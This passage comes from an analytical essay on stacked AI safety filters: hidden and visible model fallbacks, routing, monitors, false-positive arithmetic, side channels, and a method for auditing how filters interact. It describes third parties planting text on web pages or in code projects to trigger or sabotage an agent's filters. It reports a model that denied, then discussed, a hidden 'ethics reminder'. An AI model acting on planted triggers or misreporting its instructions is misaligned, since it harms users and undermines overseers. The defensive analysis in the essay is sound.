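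But a company that trains frontier models can easily do 160 runs, and Anthropic had announced in the card what to look for. The owner of a travel app is much less likely to run such a test. So the secrecy would have been less of an obstacle to the developers Anthropic was worried about than to ordinary customers who set off the safeguard by mistake.

A hidden safeguard could plausibly also be narrower. If people can probe a filter's boundary, its developer has reason to block some harmless requests near it as a margin of safety. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a margin. After the reversal, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

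The published figures don't show whether the hidden version was more accurate. The 0.03% is the share of traffic it would affect, not the share of its flags that would be wrong. If one request in 10,000 was frontier development and the safeguard caught every one, two-thirds of its flags would still be mistakes. The 0.03% also isn't comparable with the 5% for the visible classifiers, which is a share of sessions and covers other topics.

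Anthropic promised the visible version for the same week, which seems to weaken the argument about speed. Hiding the original safeguard saved only a few days if the replacement was good from the start. If a robust visible safeguard takes a long time to build, the replacement was probably either easy to evade or prone to flagging harmless requests. The revised card suggests the second problem, since Anthropic says there that it put robustness and coverage first and would improve precision after launch.

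Anthropic was right to reverse the decision. It could also have tried a delayed notice, such as a weekly list of the requests whose answers it had weakened. That would have made probing much slower while still letting honest users find out why an answer was bad, though perhaps too late to save their work.

### How secrecy hides faults

According to the card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. These failures appeared alongside signs of distress, which Anthropic was monitoring as part of its research into whether AI systems have welfare. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress. If a similar fault had reached customers, they would have seen the model repeatedly get stuck and would have had no reason to suspect a filter.

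Visible fallbacks let outside testers separate a model's performance from the effects of its safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included Opus's fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. If the safeguard had been hidden, both firms would have had only a blended score.

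Anthropic also reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallbacks | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

If the fallbacks explain the whole gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, each fallback lowered the score on its task by about 18 percentage points on average, much more than the 5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 over the full set. Perhaps Opus is unusually weak at the tasks that get flagged, or changing models partway through a task itself lowers the score. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is also small enough that chance could explain part of it.

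People can complain about a fallback they can see. The day after Fable 5 launched, a reporter for Understanding AI asked it what protein is, which triggered a downgrade. By the time Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* appeared, at most a few days into the dispute, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have found the problem on its own, but a customer could have reported it because the downgrade was visible.

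### Who would want a weaker model?

The protein question also shows how people can learn what triggers a filter when they can see it act. For a short time, anyone could apparently move a conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 by asking this simple question. It may have worked reliably, although the reporter mentions only one attempt before the fix.

Users had little reason to trigger a fallback to Opus on purpose, since anyone who prefers Opus can select it directly. The accounts of Fable 5 discussed here describe people who were annoyed by fallbacks, and none who wanted them. It is unknown whether anyone has used a fallback as an accidental control.

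Third parties have a better motive to trigger the classifiers. A site owner who dislikes AI agents could add a few paragraphs of virology to a page to try to switch visitors' Claude to a weaker model. On the API, where the default is a block, the same text might stop an agent entirely, much as the published test string once did. This is speculative, since Anthropic doesn't say how readily the classifiers fire on text from a web page. Fallback models also have an advantage over refusals here, because the visitor still gets an answer and the site owner gains less.

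A hidden safeguard is useless to someone looking for an off switch, because they can't see whether it worked, but it is better suited to sabotage. If text in a shared code project could have set off the original Fable 5 safeguard, a rival could have planted notes about training large models and made Claude less useful to everyone working on the project. The rival could have tested the notes beforehand on another account, and the people affected would have had no reason to run 160 tests.

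### How the fallbacks changed after June

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after launch and restored it around the start of July with another classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls.

Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, it made the filter much less strict by rewriting the rules for what the classifier should catch and retraining the classifier. It reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing, which suggests that most of the earlier ones were unnecessary under the revised rules. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

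Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announces the next version, says that the cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, but later applies the 60% to a different measure, all interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the improvement comes from a policy change, because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. A filter can fire less often because its developer allows more, without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

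The fallback model now depends on the topic. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, flagged cybersecurity tasks went to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology tasks went to Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 also sends exchanges flagged as cybersecurity risks to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 did. A user who sees "Opus" in a notice may therefore need to know which Opus model it means and which filter triggered the switch. The Fable 5.1 announcement doesn't mention the safeguard for frontier model development, so its later status is unclear.

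### Routing and reminders in other products

Other disclosed or suspected actions differ a good deal in what they reveal to users.

| Action | Trigger | What the user sees | Known false-positive rate | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable's cyber and biology fallbacks | Requests on those topics | A notice in the apps, or a refusal with a reason on the API | None, only the share of sessions affected | Still active in Fable 5.1, but narrower |
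| Fable 5's hidden limit | Help with frontier model development | Nothing | None | Replaced by a visible fallback in June 2026 |
| ChatGPT's safety routing | Signs of distress, or sensitive and emotional topics | The model's name, if the user asks | None | In testing in September 2025, unclear since |
| Claude's self-assessment | Every reply | Probably nothing | 1% | In use in October 2026 |
| Claude's suspected "ethics reminder" | Reversed or scrambled text | Perhaps a mention in the displayed reasoning | None | Unconfirmed |

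OpenAI's routing is meant to move people to a more careful model, not a weaker one. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced it on 2 September 2025. Reece (2025) quotes the trigger as "signs of acute distress" and reports that the routing applies whichever model the person has selected. By late September, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, was describing the trigger more broadly, as "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Routing happens message by message, and each switch is temporary.

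Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But people will ask only if they suspect a switch, and heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* points out that the model can change without the user noticing. Some users clearly did notice something, since Turley was responding to strong reactions about GPT-4o, an older model. With a notice like Anthropic's, they would not have had to work out what had happened, although a person in distress might be upset to learn that a filter had flagged their message.

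A user could in principle fake distress to get a slower, more careful model, but this would be a poor control. They would probably have to fake it in every message, and the answer might address their feelings instead of their question.

A filter can also change the text a model works from without switching models. OpenAI has described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier remarks that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation. They may well help ChatGPT recognise a person in danger, since a message can look harmless without its history. But the trigger and its effect can then be in different chats, which makes the connection hard for a user to find.

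After each of Claude's replies, Anthropic adds an instruction asking the model to assess the conversation's safety. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that on Fable 5 this self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessment includes a priority score for human review, so a false flag probably wastes a reviewer's time without changing the reply the user has just read.

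Evidence about reminders that arrive before the reply is much weaker. In *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*, usize (2026) describes sending Claude a harmless greeting written backwards to try to set off a filter. In its displayed reasoning, Claude mentioned that an "ethics reminder" seemed to have triggered automatically. When asked about it, Claude denied that any such reminder existed, then discussed it, then suggested it had invented the reminder. usize accepts that it may have. The reminder may well be real, but a model's account of its hidden instructions can't establish that.

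In the same experiment, usize also accidentally triggered a fallback. After one conversation stopped abruptly, every further test switched usize from Opus 4.7 to the older Sonnet 4. usize suspected that Anthropic had flagged the account, but all the tests were similar, so a filter that judged each message separately could have produced the same result. Asking an ordinary question from the same account would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

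## Why stacked components behave in ways nobody designed

Google didn't intend to give people a way to turn off AI Overviews, and Anthropic didn't intend its test string to keep Claude off personal websites. Telephone companies saw similar unexpected behaviour decades earlier, when they began adding optional services to ordinary phone calls. Engineers use the term "feature interaction" for behaviour that appears only when two or more components run together, though each works as specified alone.

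### Two services and one phone call

The classic example involves two phone services that handle calls arriving while the customer is already on the line. Call forwarding on busy sends the new caller to another number, while call waiting lets the customer answer. Turner and Magill (2013), in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*, point out that the two services conflict when a customer has both. Each service can pass all its own tests, since neither specification defines what happens when both are on.

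Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, say that two features interact if one behaves differently depending on whether the other is present. By this definition, which works for any software, every safety filter interacts with its core system, because the filter is there to change what the product does. Many interactions are intended and useful, as Zave (1999) stresses in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, but the ones that nobody specified cause trouble.

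Interactions are common even in small systems. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) examined eight ordinary phone features and found specified interactions in 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Detecting interactions is hard even when engineers can describe each feature exactly, which they can't do for a trained classifier. Au and Atlee wrote formal models of 15 of the 19 features in an industry benchmark, and their software detected 11 of the benchmark's 23 interactions.

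Some of the phone problems closely resemble the AI cases. Automatic callback rings a caller back when a busy line becomes free, but the caller can switch it on only after getting a busy signal. If the other person has call waiting, the caller never gets that signal. The Wikipedia agent's operator may likewise have been waiting for an error that never came.

Griffeth also found that a phone could ring for three reasons, including that the customer had hung up while another call was on hold. In Griffeth's household, people often answered the phone and heard their own voicemail menu. A missing AI Overview is similarly ambiguous.

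*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and argues that the risk comes less from single tool calls than from combinations, since the output of one tool can determine which tool the model calls next and with what instructions.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for such combinations in agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools. They ran each task with neither of two updates, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with both updates but safe in the other three versions. They found 43 such failures without any attacker involved. In their illustration, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and another adds a bank account to those the group can use. Bob gains access to the account only if both updates are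 made.

Failures occurred in 14% of eligible pairs in one benchmark and 1.5% in another, so there is no general rate. Another 18 failures occurred only when three updates were combined, even though every pair of those updates was safe. Checking all combinations soon becomes impractical. With ten versions each of the memory, instructions and tools, there are 1,300 combinations across components, and with a hundred of each there are more than a million.

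### Behaviour that people come to rely on

Feature interaction can explain how an unplanned behaviour arises, but the behaviour becomes a control only when people start using it. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, describes this second step. It holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation promises. For example, other programs may come to rely on a function being fast, even if nobody promised speed.

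People who add swear words to their searches to get rid of AI summaries rely on Google's search in this way. The law is especially plausible at Google's scale. AI Overviews has 2.5 billion monthly users, so a habit shared by one in a million of them would involve about 2,500 people.

Hyrum's law comes from experience with software libraries, where engineers often have to preserve quirks because removing one breaks other people's programs. Users of an accidental control have much less leverage. If Google ended the swearing trick, they could complain or find another trick. The law is a good reason to expect accidental controls in popular products, but not to expect them to last.

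*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes a related problem with "undeclared consumers", which are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. When the team improves the model, it may break these systems without knowing they exist. The bloggers who put Claude's test string on their pages were undeclared consumers of Anthropic's filter, and they lost their protection when the company disabled the string.

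Sculley and colleagues also warn about old experimental code that stays in a live system. Such code apparently caused the trading firm Knight Capital to lose $465 million in 45 minutes. A test string that still works in every customer's conversations is a much milder case of the same carelessness.

### Changing one component changes others

The best-known idea in *Hidden Technical Debt* is the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns the weights for all its inputs together, so changing one input can alter the effect of all the others. The principle also covers thresholds, training settings and the choice of data. A team therefore can't improve one part and assume the rest of the system will behave as before.

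Filters that are language models seem to be sensitive in this way. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guard models on more than 6,000 harmful queries and their answers, with and without retrieved documents in the guard model's input. Adding documents changed some verdicts. The number of documents made little difference, but documents relevant to the query caused more changes. A search team could therefore change what a safety filter blocks just by improving the search results. If swearing removes AI Overviews because of the pages it brings up, a change to Google's ranking could accidentally stop the trick from working.

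Improving a filter can make the whole product less safe. Suppose two filters each miss ten of 100 harmful requests, but never the same ones, so together they miss none. A new version of one filter misses only six, but three of those are among the ten that the other filter misses, so the product now lets those three through. Sculley and colleagues describe this problem for any group of models that works well because its members make different mistakes.

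Defences built into a model can conflict too. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys cases in which a defence against one risk raises or lowers the model's exposure to another. For example, training a model to withstand manipulated inputs can increase risks to privacy and fairness, according to *Amulet* (2025), which presents software for studying these effects. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that many such effects come from how closely a model fits and memorises its training data, but *Amulet* notes that nobody has yet tested all the likely factors together.

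### What a filter gives away by blocking

Anyone who can see a filter block something learns a little about what the filter is looking for. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) showed that this can expose private information that the model alone would not reveal.

One of the researchers' targets was GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, which had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching its training data. The filter was supposed to stop Copilot from copying, but it also meant that any code Copilot produced was probably not in the training data. They tested it with code that people had added to a popular project on known dates. Copilot could produce all the code added after October 2021, so its training data had probably been collected by then.

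In a simulation, a similar filter used a block list that included 1,000 secret keys. An attack recovered about 90% of the keys using hundreds of thousands of queries. The model had never trained on the keys, so the leak came entirely from the filter.

Some filters compare each query with other users' earlier queries, to catch attackers who spread their work over several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues submitted images to a filter of this kind and could tell from its rejections, without error, which of 2,000 images someone else had already submitted. Comparing queries only within each account would protect privacy, but the filter would miss attackers who use several accounts.

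ChatGPT's name filter leaked information in the same way, since people could find entries on OpenAI's unpublished list by trying one name after another.

A leak isn't always a good reason to remove a filter. Debenedetti and colleagues found that deleting duplicates from training data also creates a side channel, but they still recommend it because models memorise duplicates so readily. The same reasoning probably applies to many safety filters, which may be worth keeping even though they leak.

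### How false positives add up

Suppose a product runs several filters on every request, and any one of them can block it. Call the filters' false-positive rates p₁, p₂ and so on, up to pₖ. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the chance of blocking a harmless request is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Each bracket is the chance that one filter lets the request through, and the request must pass them all. If five filters each have a 1% chance of mistakenly blocking a request, the chance of at least one mistaken block is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9% per turn. Twenty turns involve 100 checks, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

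Real filters are unlikely to be independent, because the same alarming words can set off several at once. If all five always misfired on the same requests, the chance of a block would be 1% per turn and about 18% over twenty turns. Turns in a conversation are also correlated. A novelist who asks about poisons may trigger filters repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday never does. Correlation concentrates false flags on fewer requests and fewer people without changing their average number, which is one per twenty-turn conversation in both examples.

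*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared this kind of calculation with a real stack of seven safeguards, using 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Strictest safeguard alone | 39% |
| Refused by at least one safeguard when each ran alone | 60% |
| Calculated as if the safeguards were independent | 81% |
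| Measured with all seven running together | 83% |

The prompts were difficult and the model, Vicuna-7B, is old and small, so these rates are a poor guide to current chatbots, but comparing them is more useful. The safeguards refused many of the same prompts when tested alone, which is why 60% is well below 81%. Part of this overlap is trivial, because the model refused eight prompts even without a safeguard, and those eight count against every safeguard. Counting them once would lower the 81% to roughly 68%.

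Yet the full stack refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the model's input, one by adding a cautious instruction and the other by running several altered copies of the prompt and taking a vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to these changes acting together and to other safeguards inspecting the altered results. The formula covers filters that only allow or block, so even a perfect correction for correlation would not have accounted for this interaction.

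### Why a low average can hide a reliable trigger

A false-positive rate is an average over the requests people send, so rare requests hardly affect it. Suppose a phrase appears in one harmless request in a million and always sets off a filter. It adds 0.0001 percentage points to the filter's false-positive rate, which nobody would notice if the rate is already 1%.

Testing on ordinary traffic probably won't find the phrase either. A random sample of 100,000 harmless requests has less than a 10% chance of including it. If it does appear, it will be one of about a thousand false positives, and the tester will have no particular reason to try it again. But a person who knows the phrase can trigger a block every time. For example, the name "David Mayer" rarely came up in most people's conversations, but it reliably caused a block when someone typed it.

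If any filter in a stack can block by itself, a user who wants a block has to set off only one, even though a jailbreak has to get past them all. The stack is therefore at least as easy to set off as its most easily triggered filter. Adding a filter gives users more ways to cause a block, unless everything that triggers it already triggers another filter.

### A classifier that blocked the clean-up

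A safety filter can make an earlier mistake worse by blocking an attempt to fix it. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether the agent may run a command. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested this mode in August 2026, shortly after Anthropic made it the default. Willison (2026) reports that the classifier let Claude start a harmful process. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and issued a command to stop the process, but the classifier blocked that command.

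The classifier made two ordinary errors, a miss followed by a false positive. The false positive alone would probably have done little damage, since refusing to stop a harmless process is usually just a nuisance. But the miss had let a harmful process start, and the false positive blocked the command to stop it. Willison doesn't explain why the classifier denied that command. Perhaps commands that kill processes look destructive without enough context, while the command that started this one looked routine.

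Zave describes a telephone version of this problem. When a customer blocks calls from an unwelcome caller, the phone doesn't ring. The unanswered call activates voicemail, and the caller leaves a message. Call blocking worked, but the designers of voicemail had treated every unanswered call alike. Other parts of a product may respond badly to a block, as they may to any other event.

Rehberger's finding is weak evidence about auto mode overall. The classifier denied the clean-up in only a few runs, and Willison doesn't say how many harmful commands it stopped in normal use. The denial also isn't an accidental control, because nobody was using it on purpose. It could become one if an attacker learned to rely on the classifier to protect a harmful process.

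Rehberger and Willison both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach. This adds another layer, but one that doesn't depend on judging whether a command is harmful. It is therefore unlikely to fail for the same reason as the classifier, and it limits the damage when the classifier is wrong.

### When another layer helps

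The basic argument for layering is strong. If two independent filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, only 1% get past both. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) shows how large the benefit can be when the model's own refusals are weak. The model answered 527 of 720 prompts from collections of harmful requests without an input filter, and 17 with one.

The filter also caused most of the refusals of harmless prompts, while the model added only three of its own. (Measuring refusals is itself prone to false positives. The study's keyword detector counted a perfectly good answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.)

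The benefit shrinks if the filters miss the same requests. For two filters with miss rates m₁ and m₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that gets past both as:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the filters' misses. If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% get past both, compared with 1% for independent filters. The second filter still stops almost half of what the first one misses, but it would stop 90% if the filters were independent. Overlapping filters therefore block fewer harmless requests but let more harmful ones through.

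In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a guard model provided most of the protection. An automated attacker succeeded 74% of the time against the bare model, 3% with the guard model added, and 2% with all seven safeguards. The difference between the last two is too small to be meaningful. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together cut the success rate to 57%, which was better than the 65% for the best of them alone but worse than the 47% expected from testing them separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

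A second kind of attack got past the same guard model 19% of the time, which weakens the case for relying on one good filter. Another safeguard stopped every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. A developer can't know in advance which attacks will come, so a layer that looks redundant may be worth keeping, provided it works differently from the others and doesn't block too many harmless requests.

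A product can also block a request only when two filters both flag it. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, the product wrongly blocks only 0.01% of them. But it also misses more harmful requests. If each filter independently catches 90% of those, the pair catches 81% when both must flag a request, compared with 99% when either can block it. Requiring both flags also makes accidental controls harder to find, because a trigger has to set off both filters. Anthropic's two-stage cascade has some of these advantages.

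Layering works best when the layers miss different things and a mistaken block does little harm. A chatbot that wrongly declines a question about bleach wastes a minute of someone's time, which is acceptable if the filter stops a serious danger. The case for layering is much weaker when a block can spread through a saved conversation, when a stranger can trigger it from a web page, or when it stops a repair. Adding a filter can then create a new failure, which developers should weigh against the harm the filter prevents.

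A fairly simple improvement for coding agents may be to make the classifier more lenient about commands that stop a process than about commands that start one. The leniency should cover only processes the agent itself started, since otherwise an attacker could use it to shut down a security monitor.

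## How to audit the interactions between safety components

A team that tests its filters one by one would miss problems like the 23 harmless prompts that only Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused. It would probably miss most accidental controls too, because filter tests usually measure whether people can get past a filter, not whether they can set it off on purpose.

### What official guidance asks for

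Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns evasion. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, suggests attacking a model without its safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. If a developer then adds safeguards, NIST suggests considering another round of attacks with the new ones in place. Following this advice would test the whole stack, but only for resistance to misuse, so a stack that blocked every request would get a perfect result. NIST also tells developers to weigh the drawbacks of safeguards against their benefits, but these attacks can't measure how much the safeguards hinder honest users.

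The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accepts evidence from attacks on "either all safeguards combined or individual components". Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes testing components separately and combining the results, because testing everything at once is often impractical. This works if a component behaves the same way alone as it does in the product. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to an engineering method for finding hazards, lists that among the assumptions behind analysing components separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 23 prompts are evidence against the assumption, at least for false positives.

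Some developers publish test results with safeguards on and off. According to *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports how often prompt injection succeeds with and without safeguards when the model writes code, operates a computer or browses the web. These figures show how much the safeguards help as a group, but not how much each one contributes or how they affect harmless requests.

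GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closer to an audit of interactions. GovAI, a research organisation, wants developers to publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts and to report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. For example, ChatGPT's blocked names caused errors in the app but not the API. GovAI adds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and don't cover the whole stack.

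More general guidance does not cover interactions between safety components. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes instructions to record whether safeguards were on or off, but excludes tests of the safeguards themselves, even automated tests of refusals. In August 2026 NIST released a draft method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A team could use this method to study interactions by making that one of its objectives.

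The six steps below include testing filters in pairs and checking whether a stranger could trigger one, neither of which the advice above recommends.

### Step 1: list every filter

The team first lists what each filter reads, what triggers it and what the product does in response. Suppose the product is a research assistant that searches the web and has eight safety layers.

| Layer | What it reads | What sets it off | What the product does |
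|---|---|---|---|
| A. Word list | The user's message | A listed word | Blocks the message |
| B. Input classifier | The whole conversation | A high harm score | Ends the conversation |
| C. Injection detector | Web pages and files | Text that looks like planted instructions | Discards the page |
| D. Safety instruction | Everything the model reads | A sensitive topic | Answers cautiously or refuses |
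| E. Activation probe | The model's internal states | Signs of a harmful answer | Switches to a fallback model |
| F. Output classifier | The answer | A high harm score | Deletes the answer |
| G. Name list | The answer | A listed name | Stops the answer |
| H. Display rule | The question and answer | A sensitive topic | Hides the answer but leaves the links |

The column listing what each filter reads is the most likely to be wrong. Layer B reads the whole conversation, including every web page the assistant has opened, though a developer may think of it as a check only on the user. The team should put a harmless test trigger in each place the text can come from and check the logs to see which filters fire. It should also note who can write text in each of those places, because strangers can trigger a filter that reads web pages.

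The list should include safety components that are easy to forget, such as a filter that a cloud supplier may apply by default or a display rule that another team may own. It should also include test hooks, like Anthropic's published string, and the model's learned refusals, even though nobody can switch the refusals off.

### Step 2: ask who would want each action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas describe, is useful here because it doesn't assume that something has to break before harm occurs. In one of their examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars were on moving ferries in Washington state, the devices worked as specified and disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

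STPA examines each action that a controller can take and looks for four ways it could lead to harm. For a filter that ends the conversation, they might be:

- The filter doesn't act when it should, and someone gets dangerous help.
- The filter acts when it shouldn't, and a student loses an afternoon's work.
- The filter acts too late, after the assistant has already sent an email.
- The effect lasts too long, and harmless messages fail because the trigger is still in the history.

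Ordinary filter tests cover missed detections and false alarms, but often leave out timing and duration. Much of the damage from Claude's test string came from how long its effects lasted.

False alarms can be serious too. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software blocked the thrust reversers in the air, where they are dangerous. The software detected a landing partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid instead of spinning normally, so the software kept the reversers blocked and the plane ran off the end.

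*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software built on language models, using a slightly longer checklist. It found that language models were good at working through the checklist systematically, though people still have to decide which of the problems identified this way need a change.

STPA is a worst-case method, so it produces a long list without ranking the entries by likelihood. The team can rank accidental controls by who would want the action and how much effort they would need to cause it. A user might want to hide a summary. A site owner might want the assistant to leave, a customer might want to escape an automated check, and someone with an embarrassing past might want the assistant to stop before it gets to their name. Typing a word takes almost no effort. Getting a page to the top of the search results can take months, but adding a sentence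 to a page already there takes a minute.

The team should test an action first if it is cheap to cause, somebody plausibly wants it, and someone else would bear the consequences.

### Step 3: run paired tests with a neutral word

A paired test is more informative with three versions: the plain request, the request with the trigger, and the request with a neutral word in the same position. The neutral word should be about as long and as common as the trigger and play the same part in the sentence. For example, if the trigger is a name, the control should be another name, and if it is a meaningless string, the control should be another such string.

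The neutral version matters because any added word can change the result. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that longer searches, questions and full sentences tended to bring up AI summaries more often in March 2025. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) cites results in which summaries appeared for 86.2% of 1,000 natural questions and 76.5% of 1,000 keyword versions.

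Suppose a search team prepares 60 question queries to test whether adding a swear word removes its summaries. At the 64.7% rate that Xu and colleagues measured for trending questions, about 39 of the queries should show a summary without the swear word. The team then adds the swear word to those 39 queries, and none shows a summary.

The trick could still fail sometimes, even though it worked in all 39 searches. If an event occurs zero times in n trials, its true rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here 3/39 is 7.7%, and an exact calculation gives 7.4%, so on similar searches the summary probably appears despite the swear word less than about 8% of the time. To lower the bound to 1%, the team would need about 300 queries that normally show a summary, which means starting with roughly 460 questions.

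Some of the 39 queries would have lost their summaries anyway. In Xu and colleagues' repeated searches, about 4% of pairs showed a summary on one day but not on the other. If half of those were losses, and summaries appeared at the study's overall rate of 13.7%, then about 15% of summaries disappeared between one search and the next, which would be about six of the 39. If about 33 queries keep their summaries with a neutral word and none do with the swear word, the swear word is clearly responsible. If only ten keep them with the neutral word, much of the effect comes from adding any word.

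The base rate also depends on the questions. At a base rate of 86.2%, for example, 52 of the 60 queries would show a summary. The team should therefore measure its own rate and run all three versions close together, in random order and in fresh sessions. The 60 queries should be different questions, because repeating one question 60 times would show little about whether the trigger works on others.

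If the team tests many candidate words, it needs to confirm any apparent triggers on new queries. If 20 harmless words each have a 5% chance of looking like a trigger by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly recommends that, when adjusting prompts, teams keep the data used for final results separate from the data used for experimenting.

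### Record every missing answer

A refusal or missing output must never count as a pass. If the team sends a harmful request to test the output classifier and the word list blocks it first, the output classifier receives no text, so its result should be recorded as "not tested". If the team records a pass, it may later remove the word list because it believes the classifier would have caught the request.

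If a test of harmless requests checks the answers only for harmful content, it will pass an empty page, an error message and an agent that stopped before it did any work. The log needs separate entries for a full answer, a partial answer, a refusal, a block, a fallback, a hidden answer, a timeout and a technical error.

Xu and colleagues' search study shows how easily different reasons for a missing summary can be confused. Google sometimes showed their crawler a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. The researchers reran those searches up to 20 times rather than recording the pages as having no summary. They also left out seven queries whose page code contained a hidden message that no AI Overview was available. This was reasonable for a study of what the summaries contain, but an audit of accidental controls should keep such cases and examine them first, since a filter may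 have caused them.

Software can sort most of the responses, but it makes mistakes, so people should check a sample, including some that the software marked as normal. They may find subtle refusals, in which the model appears to help but leaves out what the user asked for.

### Step 4: switch layers off one at a time and in pairs

Once the team has a reliable trigger, it can find the cause by removing layers. It should do this in a test environment, with harmless prompts and no real users.

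Disabling one layer at a time is a good start but can mislead. If the trigger sets off both the word list and the input classifier, the request stays blocked until both are off, so disabling only one suggests it made no difference.

The opposite can also happen. For example, the safety instruction may lead the model to add a warning about poisons, and the output classifier may then delete the answer because of that warning. Neither layer would cause the block alone, so removing either one ends it.

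Eight layers that can each be on or off have 256 combinations. Testing only the full stack, the eight versions with one layer off and the 28 with two layers off reduces this to 37. Running 60 queries in each of the three wordings from step 3 takes 6,660 requests for these 37 versions, compared with 46,080 for all 256. With 60 queries per wording, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so small differences between versions mean little. Comparing 36 versions with the full stack will also produce about two apparently significant differences by chance, so the team should rerun the tests for any that look important.

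Auditors can get by with far fewer runs by using covering arrays, a method from software testing. A covering array is a set of runs chosen so that every combination of settings for any two components appears at least once. For eight components, six runs are enough.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | off | off | off | off | on | on | on |
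| 3 | off | off | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| 4 | on | on | off | off | on | off | off | on |
| 5 | off | on | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | off | on | off | off |

For any two layers, the table includes a run with both on, one with both off, and one with each on alone. Both are on in run 1. Each layer is off in exactly three of runs 2 to 6, and no two layers are off in the same three. Any two groups of three chosen from five runs overlap, so at least one run has both layers off. Because the two groups differ, each layer is also on in a run where the other is off.

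The six runs need only 1,080 requests, so a team could repeat them after every release. The 37 versions are better for finding a cause, because the six runs change several layers at once. If the block disappears in run 2, for example, any of the five missing layers could be responsible.

### What pairwise coverage misses

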